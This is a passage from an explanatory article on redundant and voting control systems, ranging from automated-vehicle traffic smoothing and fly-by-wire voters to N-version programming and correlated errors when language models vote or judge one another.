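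The third version needed no observer and was less effective. It averaged the car's own speed over 38 seconds, roughly the time for one lap, so the averaging period depended on the size of the ring. A car on an open road has no lap time. The ring was also a favourable setting because it had a single lane and the controlled car met the same wave on every lap. Each version was run only once, so the differences between them may partly be due to chance.

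### A hundred cars on a highway

The CIRCLES consortium, a group of US universities working with Nissan and the state of Tennessee, tested the idea on Interstate 24 near Nashville in November 2022. Its 100 vehicles drove among ordinary rush-hour traffic. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)* describes two layers of control. A central speed planner sent target speeds to the vehicles over the mobile network, and a controller in each vehicle adjusted the speed using that vehicle's own sensors.

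*Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé et al., 2024) reports that the planner relied on traffic data about three minutes old and averaged over stretches of 500 to 800 metres. At 20 metres per second, a car travels 3.6 kilometres in three minutes, so such data can warn of a jam further ahead but are useless for keeping a safe distance from the car in front. As on the power grid, the central layer handled the slow part of the task and left the fast part to local controllers. The vehicles did not communicate with each other.

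*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of one of the 100 cars. Its controller calculated three accelerations and used the lowest. The first left the car able to stop if the car ahead braked as hard as possible, the second moved it towards the target speed, and the third allowed for the expected movements of the car ahead. If the car lost its connection to the planner, the controller estimated a target speed from the recent speed of the car ahead. Losing the signal from the front sensor was more serious, because the controller could then greatly overestimate the gap. This happened several times during the experiment.

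Roadside cameras tracked all the traffic. The variance of speed was 50% lower over the 1.4 kilometres behind the car than in front of it, compared with a reduction of about 96% for the best version on the ring. The 50% is a rough estimate because it comes from one car on one morning, and traffic ahead of and behind a car can differ for other reasons. The smoothing was strongest within 200 to 400 metres of the car, and oscillations reappeared about 600 metres back, where drivers were again amplifying small disturbances.

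That distance gives a rough idea of how many controlled cars a road would need. If cars in dense traffic are 25 metres apart, 600 metres of one lane holds 24 cars, so about 4% would have to be controlled cars, evenly spaced. The project's own page, Vanderbilt University's *CIRCLES*, gives a similar figure of about 5%. Hayat and colleagues had expected only 1 to 3% during the trial, which would leave stretches where waves could grow back before the next controlled car arrived.

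## Flight-control computers that vote

Each car on the highway controls only its own speed, but in a fly-by-wire aircraft several computers compute the same movement of the same control surface. This is committee control in the strict sense. The pilot's controls send electrical signals to the computers, and the computers command hydraulic actuators that move surfaces such as the elevator, which tips the nose up or down. A wrong command can break the aircraft within seconds, so designers install several computers, which then require a rule for combining their outputs.

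### The arithmetic of two out of three

Suppose three computers calculate the same command, and a device called a voter passes on whatever at least two of them agree on. Each computer fails during a flight with probability p, independently of the others. The system fails if exactly two computers fail or if all three do:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

With p = 0.01, the group's probability of failure is about 0.0003, roughly 34 times lower than a single computer's. Using five computers with a majority of three would lower it to about 0.00001.

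These figures assume that the computers fail independently. Suppose one in ten of each computer's failures has a cause that disables all the computers at once, such as a power surge or a mistake in shared software. The probability of losing a group of three is then about 0.0012, four times as high as the formula predicts. Adding two more computers would only reduce it to 0.001, because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the common cause.

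Voting also stops helping if the computers are too unreliable. When each computer's probability of failure, p, is 0.5, a group of three is exactly as reliable as one computer, and when p is higher, the group is less reliable. If computers fail at a constant rate and nobody repairs them, a voting group of three lasts on average five-sixths as long as a single computer. Voting suits aircraft because flights are short and mechanics can replace a failed computer before the next flight.

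### Majority, middle value and monitoring

A majority vote works well for yes-or-no signals, such as whether the landing gear is down. It works less well for numbers, because healthy computers produce identical results only if they use identical inputs and run in step. If three computers command elevator angles of 4.0, 4.1 and 4.2 degrees, no angle has a majority.

Middle-value selection avoids this problem by passing on the middle command, 4.1. If the third computer fails and commands 25 degrees, the selected value is still 4.1, whereas the average would jump to 11. If it commands −25 degrees, the selected value becomes 4.0. With one faulty computer out of three, the result always stays within the range of the two healthy computers' commands. *Methods and apparatus for implementing mid-value selection functions* (Yeh, 2007) describes a version of this method for fly-by-wire aircraft.

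Like averaging, selection keeps the total gain the same for any number of computers, because only one command reaches the actuator.

A voter can mask a fault, but the faulty computer is still there, and a second fault could then defeat the vote. Designers therefore add monitoring by comparison, which disconnects a computer if its output stays too far from the others for too long. Tightening the threshold catches more real faults but also disconnects more healthy computers over small differences. When only two computers remain, a comparison can detect a disagreement but cannot show which computer is faulty, so each computer also needs to test itself.

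In some designs, each computer has two halves, called command and monitor, that calculate the same output. If their results differ, the computer shuts down and another takes over. This needs no majority vote, but a wrong command may reach the control surface before the monitor reacts.

### Why agreement is itself hard

Voting on outputs depends on the healthy computers having started from the same inputs. But a faulty component can send different values to different computers. A weak electrical signal, for example, may register as a 1 in one receiver and a 0 in another. Engineers had generally assumed that a system of three processors could tolerate a fault in one of them, until *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, by Pease, Shostak and Lamport, proved that this kind of fault can defeat any three-processor system.

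Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) restated the problem as a story about Byzantine generals, and engineers have called these faults Byzantine ever since. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, who can exchange messages, but some of the generals may be traitors. A solution has to meet two conditions:

1. All loyal lieutenants follow the same order.
2. If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant follows the order he sent.

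With three generals and one traitor, no solution exists. Lecture notes from Imperial College London demonstrate this by comparing two cases.

| | Case A: lieutenant 2 is the traitor | Case B: the commander is the traitor |
|---|---|---|
| Commander's order to lieutenant 1 | Attack | Attack |
| Commander's order to lieutenant 2 | Attack | Retreat |
| Lieutenant 2's report to lieutenant 1 | "He told me to retreat" (false) | "He told me to retreat" (true) |

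Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases, so he must act the same way in both. In case A the commander is loyal, so lieutenant 1 must attack, and he therefore attacks in case B too. In case B, lieutenant 2 has an order to retreat and a report that lieutenant 1 was ordered to attack. He can't rule out that the commander is loyal and lieutenant 1 is lying, so he must retreat. One loyal lieutenant attacks while the other retreats, which violates the first condition.

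Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two which order he received, then follows the majority of the three versions he has. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two correct versions, one from the commander and one from the other loyal lieutenant. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants report honestly, so they have the same three versions and make the same decision.

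Tolerating m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals, so two traitors require at least seven. The number of messages rises much faster, from 9 for four generals to 156 for seven in Lamport and colleagues' method.

Unforgeable signatures make the problem easier. Lieutenant 2 could no longer invent an order to retreat in case A, and in case B the two lieutenants could compare the commander's signed orders and discover that he had contradicted himself. According to Pease and colleagues, 2m + 1 processors are then enough to tolerate m faults, so three can tolerate one.

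Many aircraft nevertheless use three computers without signatures. Once the healthy computers have the same inputs, 2m + 1 computers are enough for a correct majority of outputs, and a good data bus makes it unlikely that receivers will get different values. If they do, middle-value selection limits the damage. Suppose two healthy computers command 4.0 and 4.2 degrees, and a faulty one sends 10 to one voter and −10 to another. The voters select 4.2 and 4.0, respectively. The theorem allows this disagreement, but it is only 0.2 degrees, which may be harmless for an elevator's position. Middle-value selection can't keep the disagreement small for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to switch flight modes.

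### Computers that fell out of step

Healthy computers can also disagree because they read or process the same data at different times. This kind of timing mismatch delayed the first Space Shuttle launch, scheduled for 10 April 1981. Four of the Shuttle's five computers ran the same primary software, and the fifth ran a separately written backup that followed the data traffic of the other four.

About 20 minutes before the scheduled launch, astronauts and technicians tried and failed to start the backup. Garman (1981), in *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World*, explains that the backup could not have started properly while the primary software was already running in the other four computers. Part of the primary software was running one cycle too early. All four primary computers had the same offset, so their comparisons with each other detected no error. The backup expected the data at a different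 time and could not synchronise with them.

The offset had about a 1 in 67 chance of arising each time the crew switched on the first computer, so a team that tested 20 starts would have had a 74% chance of missing it. Earlier software changes had introduced the fault, and in a later abstract, *STS-1 Failure to Sync*, Garman attributes the delay to "change". NASA launched two days late and fully understood the fault only after the launch. The separate backup revealed the fault, which another copy of the primary software would not have done.

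Designers can avoid synchronising the computers by letting each run on its own clock. The AFTI/F-16, an experimental fighter of the 1980s, had three digital computers that worked this way, with an analogue backup. But the computers then sample their sensors at slightly different moments. If a command is changing at 50 degrees per second, two healthy computers that sample 10 milliseconds apart will differ by half a degree. Small differences can also grow. For instance, if the software changes its behaviour when a measurement crosses a threshold, two computers with readings on either side of it may calculate quite different commands.

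The designers allowed for this with a 15% failure threshold, and the actuators followed the command of one selected computer. On the 44th test flight, however, timing differences and sensor noise made the outputs diverge so far that each computer classified the other two as failed, although none had failed. The pilot flew home on a single digital computer. The analogue backup did not take over because the designers had not anticipated two computers failing at the same time. Mackall (1988), in *Development and Flight Test Experiences With a Flight-Crucial Digital Control System*, concluded that design oversights had caused more serious problems in the tests than hardware failures or programming errors. Much of the design's complexity came from its redundancy, which was meant to protect against faults but also caused them.

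A similar disagreement occurred in 2020 on China Airlines flight CI-202, an Airbus A330 landing in Taipei. *A real-world Byzantine failure*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, summarises the official report. The command and monitor halves of the primary flight computers were not synchronised closely enough, so they read changing inputs at different moments, disagreed about the values and shut the computers down. All three primary computers had the same design, so one landing could disable them all. The post presents this as an instance of the Byzantine generals problem, which is a useful but somewhat loose comparison because no component had to send false data.

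### Actuators that strain against each other

Large control surfaces often have two or three actuators, so that the surface can still be controlled if one fails. Each actuator holds its position very stiffly, so small differences in calibration can cause a force fight, in which the actuators push in opposite directions even when the computers agree perfectly.

Suppose two actuators each apply full force when they are 1 millimetre from their target, and their position sensors disagree by half a millimetre. The surface settles halfway between the two targets, so each actuator is a quarter of a millimetre from its own target and pushes against the other with a quarter of its full force. The surface is almost in the right place, but the strain continues as long as the system is on and can fatigue the structure. If the actuators' controllers also accumulate past errors, the opposing forces keep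 growing until an actuator reaches its limit, much as load drifts between two power-station governors with different references.

The Shuttle's four primary computers voted through physical force, in a "force fight". Each computer sent its own command to the actuator of a steering surface, where four hydraulic ports pushed on a common mechanism. If one computer failed, the three healthy ports could overpower the fourth. This avoided the need for an electronic voter, which could itself fail, but the four ports still shared one mechanism.

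### The Boeing 777

Boeing combined several of these methods in the 777. The aircraft has three digital flight computers and four units called actuator control electronics, which FlightGlobal describes as primarily analogue. The four units read the positions of the pilot's controls and the actuators, send them to the flight computers over three data buses, and drive the actuators. Boeing divided the control surfaces among them to match the aircraft's hydraulic systems, so the complete failure of one unit has the same effect as a hydraulic failure, which the aircraft must survive anyway. If all three digital computers fail, the analogue units can still pass the pilot's commands to the surfaces.

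The flight computers are not synchronised, so their commands differ slightly even when all three are working correctly. If each actuator on a control surface followed a different computer, the actuators would push against each other, which is called a force fight. A Boeing patent, Jackson's *Method and apparatus for implementing a databus voter* (1996), prevents this with a voter that selects one of the three computers' commands for the actuators on a common surface and keeps faulty commands from reaching them. In the aircraft, each flight computer broadcasts its proposed command, receives the other two proposals, and selects the middle one.

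Actuators that receive the same command still differ from one another, so those moving the same surface can push against each other in a "force fight". *Boeing B-777* (2001), a handbook chapter on the aircraft's flight controls, therefore treats eliminating force fights as a function separate from selecting the command. A typical method is to measure the load on each actuator and adjust each command slightly until the actuators share the load.

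Each flight computer also contains three processors from different manufacturers, which reduces the risk of one hardware fault affecting all three. But different processors cannot protect against mistakes in the requirements or design errors shared by all versions of a program. The 777 tolerates unsynchronised computers better than the AFTI/F-16 did because its designers planned for differences between them at every stage, from the selection of commands to the load on the actuators. This required extensive knowledge at design time and a lot of extra hardware.

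### The A320 recall

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose suddenly pitched down. The plane lost only about 100 feet, but 22 of the 124 people on board suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. This account comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), as published in NTSB Reports' *October 30, 2025 · Airbus A320-232 · N605JB* (2025).

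The A320 has two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs). One normally controls the elevator and the other can take over, so no majority vote decides the command. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries* quotes the airline's report to the regulator, in which technicians identified ELAC 2 as the cause of the upset and replaced it. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, from the French accident investigation bureau (BEA), adds that the upset lasted 4 to 5 seconds before the autopilot corrected it and probably happened while one ELAC was taking over from the other.

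Four weeks later, Airbus told airlines to replace the latest ELAC software, version L104, before the next flight. Airbus's *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025) attributes the problem to one type of ELAC being vulnerable to solar flares when running this software. In the worst case, the elevator could move far enough to overload the aircraft's structure. Earlier versions did not have the vulnerability, so the fix was to reinstall the previous one, L103+, on both computers, which took about three hours of work per aircraft. The recall covered around 6,000 aircraft worldwide. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that about 550 of them were in the United States. AeroMorning's *Why Has the ELAC L104 Alert Turned into a Global Recall?* notes that L104 was itself a safety upgrade, intended to reduce the risk of losing control in flight.

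A high-energy particle can change a single bit in a computer's memory or processor from 0 to 1 or back. *Single Event Upset*, an analysis by SIDC, Belgium's space-weather centre, reports that Airbus tested possible causes on a simulator with real aircraft components and ruled out everything except such a bit flip. The bit flip was therefore inferred by elimination rather than recorded directly. The centre found no solar particle storm in progress that day, so it considers a cosmic ray from outside the solar system more likely than a solar flare.

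Redundancy should handle a bit flip, because one particle normally affects only one computer. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) explains that avionics designers rely mainly on redundant channels, with protection in the software as a second defence. Daniels worked on landing-gear software for the Airbus A380 that kept three copies of all critical data, one with every bit inverted, so that the program could detect a corrupted copy and restore it from another. Airbus has not published the details, but Daniels guesses that L104 introduced a new function that the other channels did not cross-check and that lacked enough software protection of this kind.

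Investigators have not yet established the cause, and the NTSB's investigation remains open. The NTSB reports that Airbus's preliminary assessment identified "a concern with ELAC software design" as a possible contributing factor. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the European regulator's emergency order in July 2026, still calls the ELAC malfunction only a possible contributing factor. It continues to bar L104 from the affected aircraft but allows other versions that Airbus approves.

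The autopilot stayed on and corrected the pitch, the second ELAC was available, and the rest of the flight was uneventful. But nothing stopped the wrong command before it moved the elevator. A middle-value selector comparing the faulty computer with two healthy ones would have blocked the command, provided that the comparison included the new function. A standby computer can take over only after something has detected the fault, and here people were injured within a few seconds. The reported switchover suggests that the system detected a fault, but investigators have not said whether the switchover ended the movement or contributed to it.

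Radiation can also make redundancy less effective even when no single particle hits two computers. During a solar storm on 11 November 2025, radiation at cruising altitude rose to nearly ten times its usual level, according to SIDC. If each computer's chance of an error rises tenfold, the chance that at least two out of three are wrong rises about a hundredfold, because it is roughly proportional to the square of that chance. The errors are still independent, but every computer on every aircraft in the region becomes less reliable at the same time.

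### What the voter has to get right

If v is the probability that the voter itself fails, the group fails with a probability of about v + 3p² − 2p³. With p = 0.01 and v = 0.001, that is 0.0013, and the voter causes about three-quarters of the failures. The voter has to be far more reliable than the computers, which is feasible only because it is so simple. A middle-value selector compares three numbers and has no model of the aircraft, so engineers can test it much more thoroughly than a flight computer.

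A voter may reliably apply a flawed rule. In 2008, an Airbus A330 on Qantas flight 72 pitched down violently over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people. One of its three air-data units was sending false spikes in the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The flight computers ignored a single spike by holding the last good value for 1.2 seconds, but a second spike could get through if it arrived just as that period ended. The other two units supplied correct data throughout, but the flight computers all used the same flawed method to combine data from the three units.

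Designers can install several voters, as Boeing did on the 777, where each flight computer selects the middle command. But the voters' outputs still have to come together at the actuators, and the actuators all move the same control surface. The voter is a central element because every command must pass through it and the aircraft depends on it completely. It is not a central controller in the usual sense, since it neither measures the flight nor calculates a response.

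## Committees of programs and language models that make the same mistakes

A vote among flight computers works only if most of them are right at the same moment. Copies of one program share all its mistakes, so engineers proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the programs vote on the result. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the idea to 1978. The method remained mostly limited to safety-critical work because N programs cost about N times as much as one.

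As with the flight computers, voting makes failures much rarer if the programs fail independently. But programs written separately do not necessarily fail separately.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They worked alone and were told not to discuss the project. Each program first had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the testing would not remove the same mistakes from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those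 of another program that had already been through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, the worst failed on about 1% of inputs, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. If programs with these failure rates failed independently, two or more would be expected to fail together on about 126 of the million inputs, but they did so on 1,255.

| Programs that failed on the same input | Number of inputs |
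|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently. A shared university does not explain the joint failures, because one program from Irvine failed on all 323 inputs where one from Virginia failed. If these two programs had failed independently, they would probably never have failed on the same input.

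Some of the shared mistakes came from gaps in the students' mathematics. A program can test whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in theory but fails in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers.

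Voting still reduced failures. In a later paper, Knight and Leveson reported an average failure rate of 0.004% for groups of three programs, about 18 times lower than for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been roughly 0.0001%, so the real groups failed more than 30 times as often as expected.

### The critics and the reply

The experiment annoyed supporters of N-version programming, especially Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, which quotes the objections at length.

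The critics blamed a casual programming process and said that 200 tests were far too few. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had also tested their own programs, and that the resulting programs were more reliable than those from any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The critics pointed to a newer UCLA study of six programs, which had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. But that study counted faults, and a vote fails when programs go wrong on the same input, even if their faults are different. Its 64-page specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, leaving the programmers less room to differ.

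Mark Joseph, one of the former students, raised an objection that has more merit than the reply allows. He argued that a voting system produces a wrong result only when programs make similar errors at the same time. Knight and Leveson also counted cases in which a majority failed in different ways, because the system then has no correct answer to pass on. The right definition depends on what the system can do when its programs disagree. Swedish State Railways ran two separate programs for signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red if the results differed, an option that exists for trains because they can stop and wait, as aircraft in flight cannot.

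Knight and Leveson had the better evidence on independence. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities, reached the same conclusion. John Kelly, one of the critics, took part in it. A stricter process might still reduce shared failures, but the critics had no controlled comparison to show this. Knight and Leveson had tested only one small problem. They objected to reliability estimates that assumed independence, but did not claim that voting was useless.

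Such estimates are hard to avoid in aviation because regulators expect a critical system to fail no more than about once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at that level of reliability.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

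Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software*, explained how programs can fail together although their authors never communicated. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written program fails on input x. Some inputs are harder than others, so θ varies. On any particular input the programs fail independently, but across all inputs

probability that one program fails = average of θ

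probability that two programs both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, two programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, because one program's failure is a sign that the input was hard.

Suppose each program fails with probability 0.1 on the same 10% of inputs and never fails on the rest. One program then fails 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. Two fail together 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.1% of the time, which is ten times the 0.01% expected if their failures were independent. The table compares this with two other ways of distributing the same 1% failure rate.

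| Where the failures occur | One program fails | Two fail together | Majority of three fails | Majority of a very large group fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs, probability 0.01 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.03% | Almost never |
| 10% of inputs, probability 0.1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.28% | Almost never |
| 1.25% of inputs, probability 0.8 | 1% | 0.8% | 1.12% | 1.25% |

In the second case, voting helps less than expected, but a larger committee can make up for it. In the third, most programs fail on the hard inputs, so voting makes the result worse, and adding members makes it even worse. Someone who knew only the 1% failure rate could not tell the three cases apart.

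Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs developed by deliberately different methods. Each method has its own θ, and the probability that a program from each method fails is

average of θ₁ × average of θ₂ + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂

The covariance can be negative, so forced diversity can in theory do better than independence, as Littlewood notes in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*. If the hard 10% of inputs for one method never overlaps with the hard 10% for the other, the two programs never fail together. Forced diversity doesn't help if the same inputs are hard for both methods, and it is difficult to find methods with different weaknesses. Knight and Leveson asked their programmers which parts of the problem had been hardest, and the answers were surprisingly similar.

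### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Language models have made extra versions of a program easy to produce. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) adapts the Knight and Leveson experiment to 69 AI coding agents and lists shared training data and overlapping model families among the reasons their programs might not be independent. The same concern applies when the models themselves vote.

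*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. Among the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, it measured how often the two chose the same answer.

| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

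The models answered separately, so their agreement did not come from talking to each other. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same architecture or a similar size. Even after allowing for these factors, more accurate models made more similar errors. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to over 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has announced any connection between them.

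Part of the agreement may come from flawed test questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong, and found cases where the models agreed because the question was flawed. Good models would tend to agree on the "wrong" answer to such a question, which would exaggerate the link between accuracy and shared error. Flawed questions are unlikely to explain all of the agreement, since shared error is also common in tasks without this kind of answer key. Kim and colleagues found it when models rated job applicants, using people's ratings as the standard.

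### Judges that favour similar models

Developers often use one language model to grade another. Suppose a judge model can answer 80 of 100 questions correctly and marks an answer right whenever it matches its own. Suppose also that when the judge and another model both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A weaker model gets 60 questions right, all of them among the judge's 80. Both are wrong on the judge's other 20, so the judge marks 12 of the weaker model's wrong answers right and gives it a score of 72. A stronger model gets 90 right, including the judge's 80. It loses 10 points on questions that only it got right and gains 6 for mistakes it shares with the judge, so its score is 86. The two scores differ by 14 points, although the true gap is 30.

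Kim and colleagues found that, on both leaderboards, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company or family, and underrated more accurate ones.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked nine language models to mark free-text answers without an answer key. They measured how similar each judge was to each candidate using multiple-choice versions of the same questions, correcting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Judges gave higher scores to more similar models, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For instance, one large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model had scored 51% on the multiple-choice test and the small Qwen model 41%. Choosing a judge from another company therefore doesn't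 guarantee independence. Like Kim and colleagues, they found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

### How many votes a panel is worth

A panel of several judges might seem to solve this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, or which of two explanations is more plausible. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. If φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, the panel's effective number of votes is

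n / (1 + (n − 1)φ)

On the first set of questions, the correlation φ was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes.

| Set of questions | Effective votes | Accuracy of the nine-judge vote | Accuracy of the best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
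| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |

The comparison is slightly unfair to the panel, because Kohli picked the best judge using the same questions used in the comparison, while a user would have to know in advance which judge to trust. But more elaborate ways of weighting the votes recovered little of the lost accuracy. Human disagreement about a question also explained less than 7% of the shortfall on MNLI, so the questions that were hard for these models were not simply the ones people find ambiguous.

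All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI questions, and they were wrong on 29 of those 319. Independent judges of this quality would almost never be unanimously wrong. An operator who treats agreement as confirmation would have no warning of these errors. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of shared failure "monoculture collapse".

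*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) calculates how far voting can reduce errors in a simple model of correlated voters. If each member errs with probability ε, and the hidden scores that determine their errors have correlation ρ, then the error rate of an infinitely large committee is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε)/√ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With ε = 20% and ρ = 0.5, no committee can get below about 12%.

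### Why pairwise correlation is not enough

The correlation between the errors of pairs of models does not determine how well a committee performs. For example, two committees, each made up of three models, A, B and C, might answer four yes-or-no questions.

| Question | Wrong in the first committee | Wrong in the second committee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | A and B |
| 2 | A | A and C |
| 3 | B | B and C |
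| 4 | C | None |

In both committees, each model gets two of the four questions wrong and each pair of models shares exactly one error, so the pairwise correlations are identical. A majority vote gets three questions right in the first committee but only one in the second. But a perfect selector would get three right in the first committee and all four in the second, because at least one member of the second committee always has the right answer.

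*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) uses this kind of selector to set an upper limit on accuracy. If every model is wrong on a proportion β of the questions, then no method that picks one of the models' answers can be right more than 1 − β of the time. Chen measured β for 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2%. With so few cases, the true figure could be from 3% to 8%, but even 3% is above the prediction.

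The limit set by questions that every model gets wrong is often less of a problem than getting close to that limit. On one set of harder questions, the best single model scored 85%, while at least one of 15 models was right on 97% of the questions. But on an easier mix of questions, Chen tried several programs that choose a model for each question, and they scored almost no better than always using the best model. When the good models disagree, the wording of a question gives little indication of which one will be right.

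*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar gap in multiple-choice legal questions. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models was right, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best model. Models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters.

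Choosing models for diversity slightly reduces their shared mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared unusually diverse groups of models with equally capable ordinary groups. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks. The largest improvement was on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark, where they gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions. They also gave 1.2 fewer correct answers per 100, because they more often failed to reach a majority. As with the Swedish signals, this trade-off is an improvement only if the system can do something safe when its members disagree.

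### A million steps without an error

Voting has been far more successful on very small tasks. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used it to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, so a model that errs once in 1,000 moves has almost no chance of finishing alone.

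The MAKER system makes a separate request to a language model for every vote on every move. Each request contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. MAKER keeps collecting answers until one has k more votes than any other.

Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to a single alternative. Any sequence of votes that ends in victory for the right answer has a mirror image, with right and wrong exchanged, in which the wrong answer wins. The winning side has exactly k more votes, so the first sequence is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. The right answer therefore wins a step with probability

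1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

and the chance of completing s steps without an error is this number to the power s. For the 20-disk puzzle, the formula gives the following chances of success.

| Error rate of one vote | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Almost 0 | 35% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 34% | 99% |

The required lead, k, grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks need few extra votes per step. Meyerson and colleagues completed the whole puzzle without an error using k = 3 and GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model.

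### Why the puzzle suited a vote

Voting worked here even though all the votes came from the same model, because most errors were random slips that another attempt was unlikely to repeat. In two test runs on the same 10,000 steps, the model never got the same step wrong both times. The prompt also contained a complete strategy, so each step had one correct answer and a program could check whether votes matched exactly. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program can also solve the puzzle. They chose it to test whether models could carry out a very long plan they were given.

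Even here, some errors were correlated. Very long or wrongly formatted responses often indicated that the model had become confused, so MAKER discarded them and asked again. This reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. One step still needed 18 votes. In the published examples from that step, the model read a list of disks from the wrong end and tried to move disk 13 onto disk 14, which was at the bottom of its stack. Two of these wrong answers contained the same illegal move but described the resulting position differently, so MAKER counted them as separate candidates. This split the wrong votes and made it easier for the right answer to get ahead.

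A vote can succeed even when most members are wrong, as long as their wrong answers are scattered. If 40% give the right answer and no wrong answer gets more than 10%, a large enough committee will choose correctly. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) shows that as one model votes more times on each question, its accuracy approaches the proportion of questions on which its most common answer is right. Extra votes remove random errors on those questions, but make a wrong answer more likely to win on the rest.

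In a long task, this condition has to hold at every step. Suppose on one of the million steps the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With k = 3, the wrong answer has a 77% chance of winning that step, and if it wins, the whole run fails. Raising k to 10 increases this chance to 98%. The remedy is to change what the voters have in common, such as by rewording the prompt or using a different model, as Meyerson and colleagues suggest for future systems.

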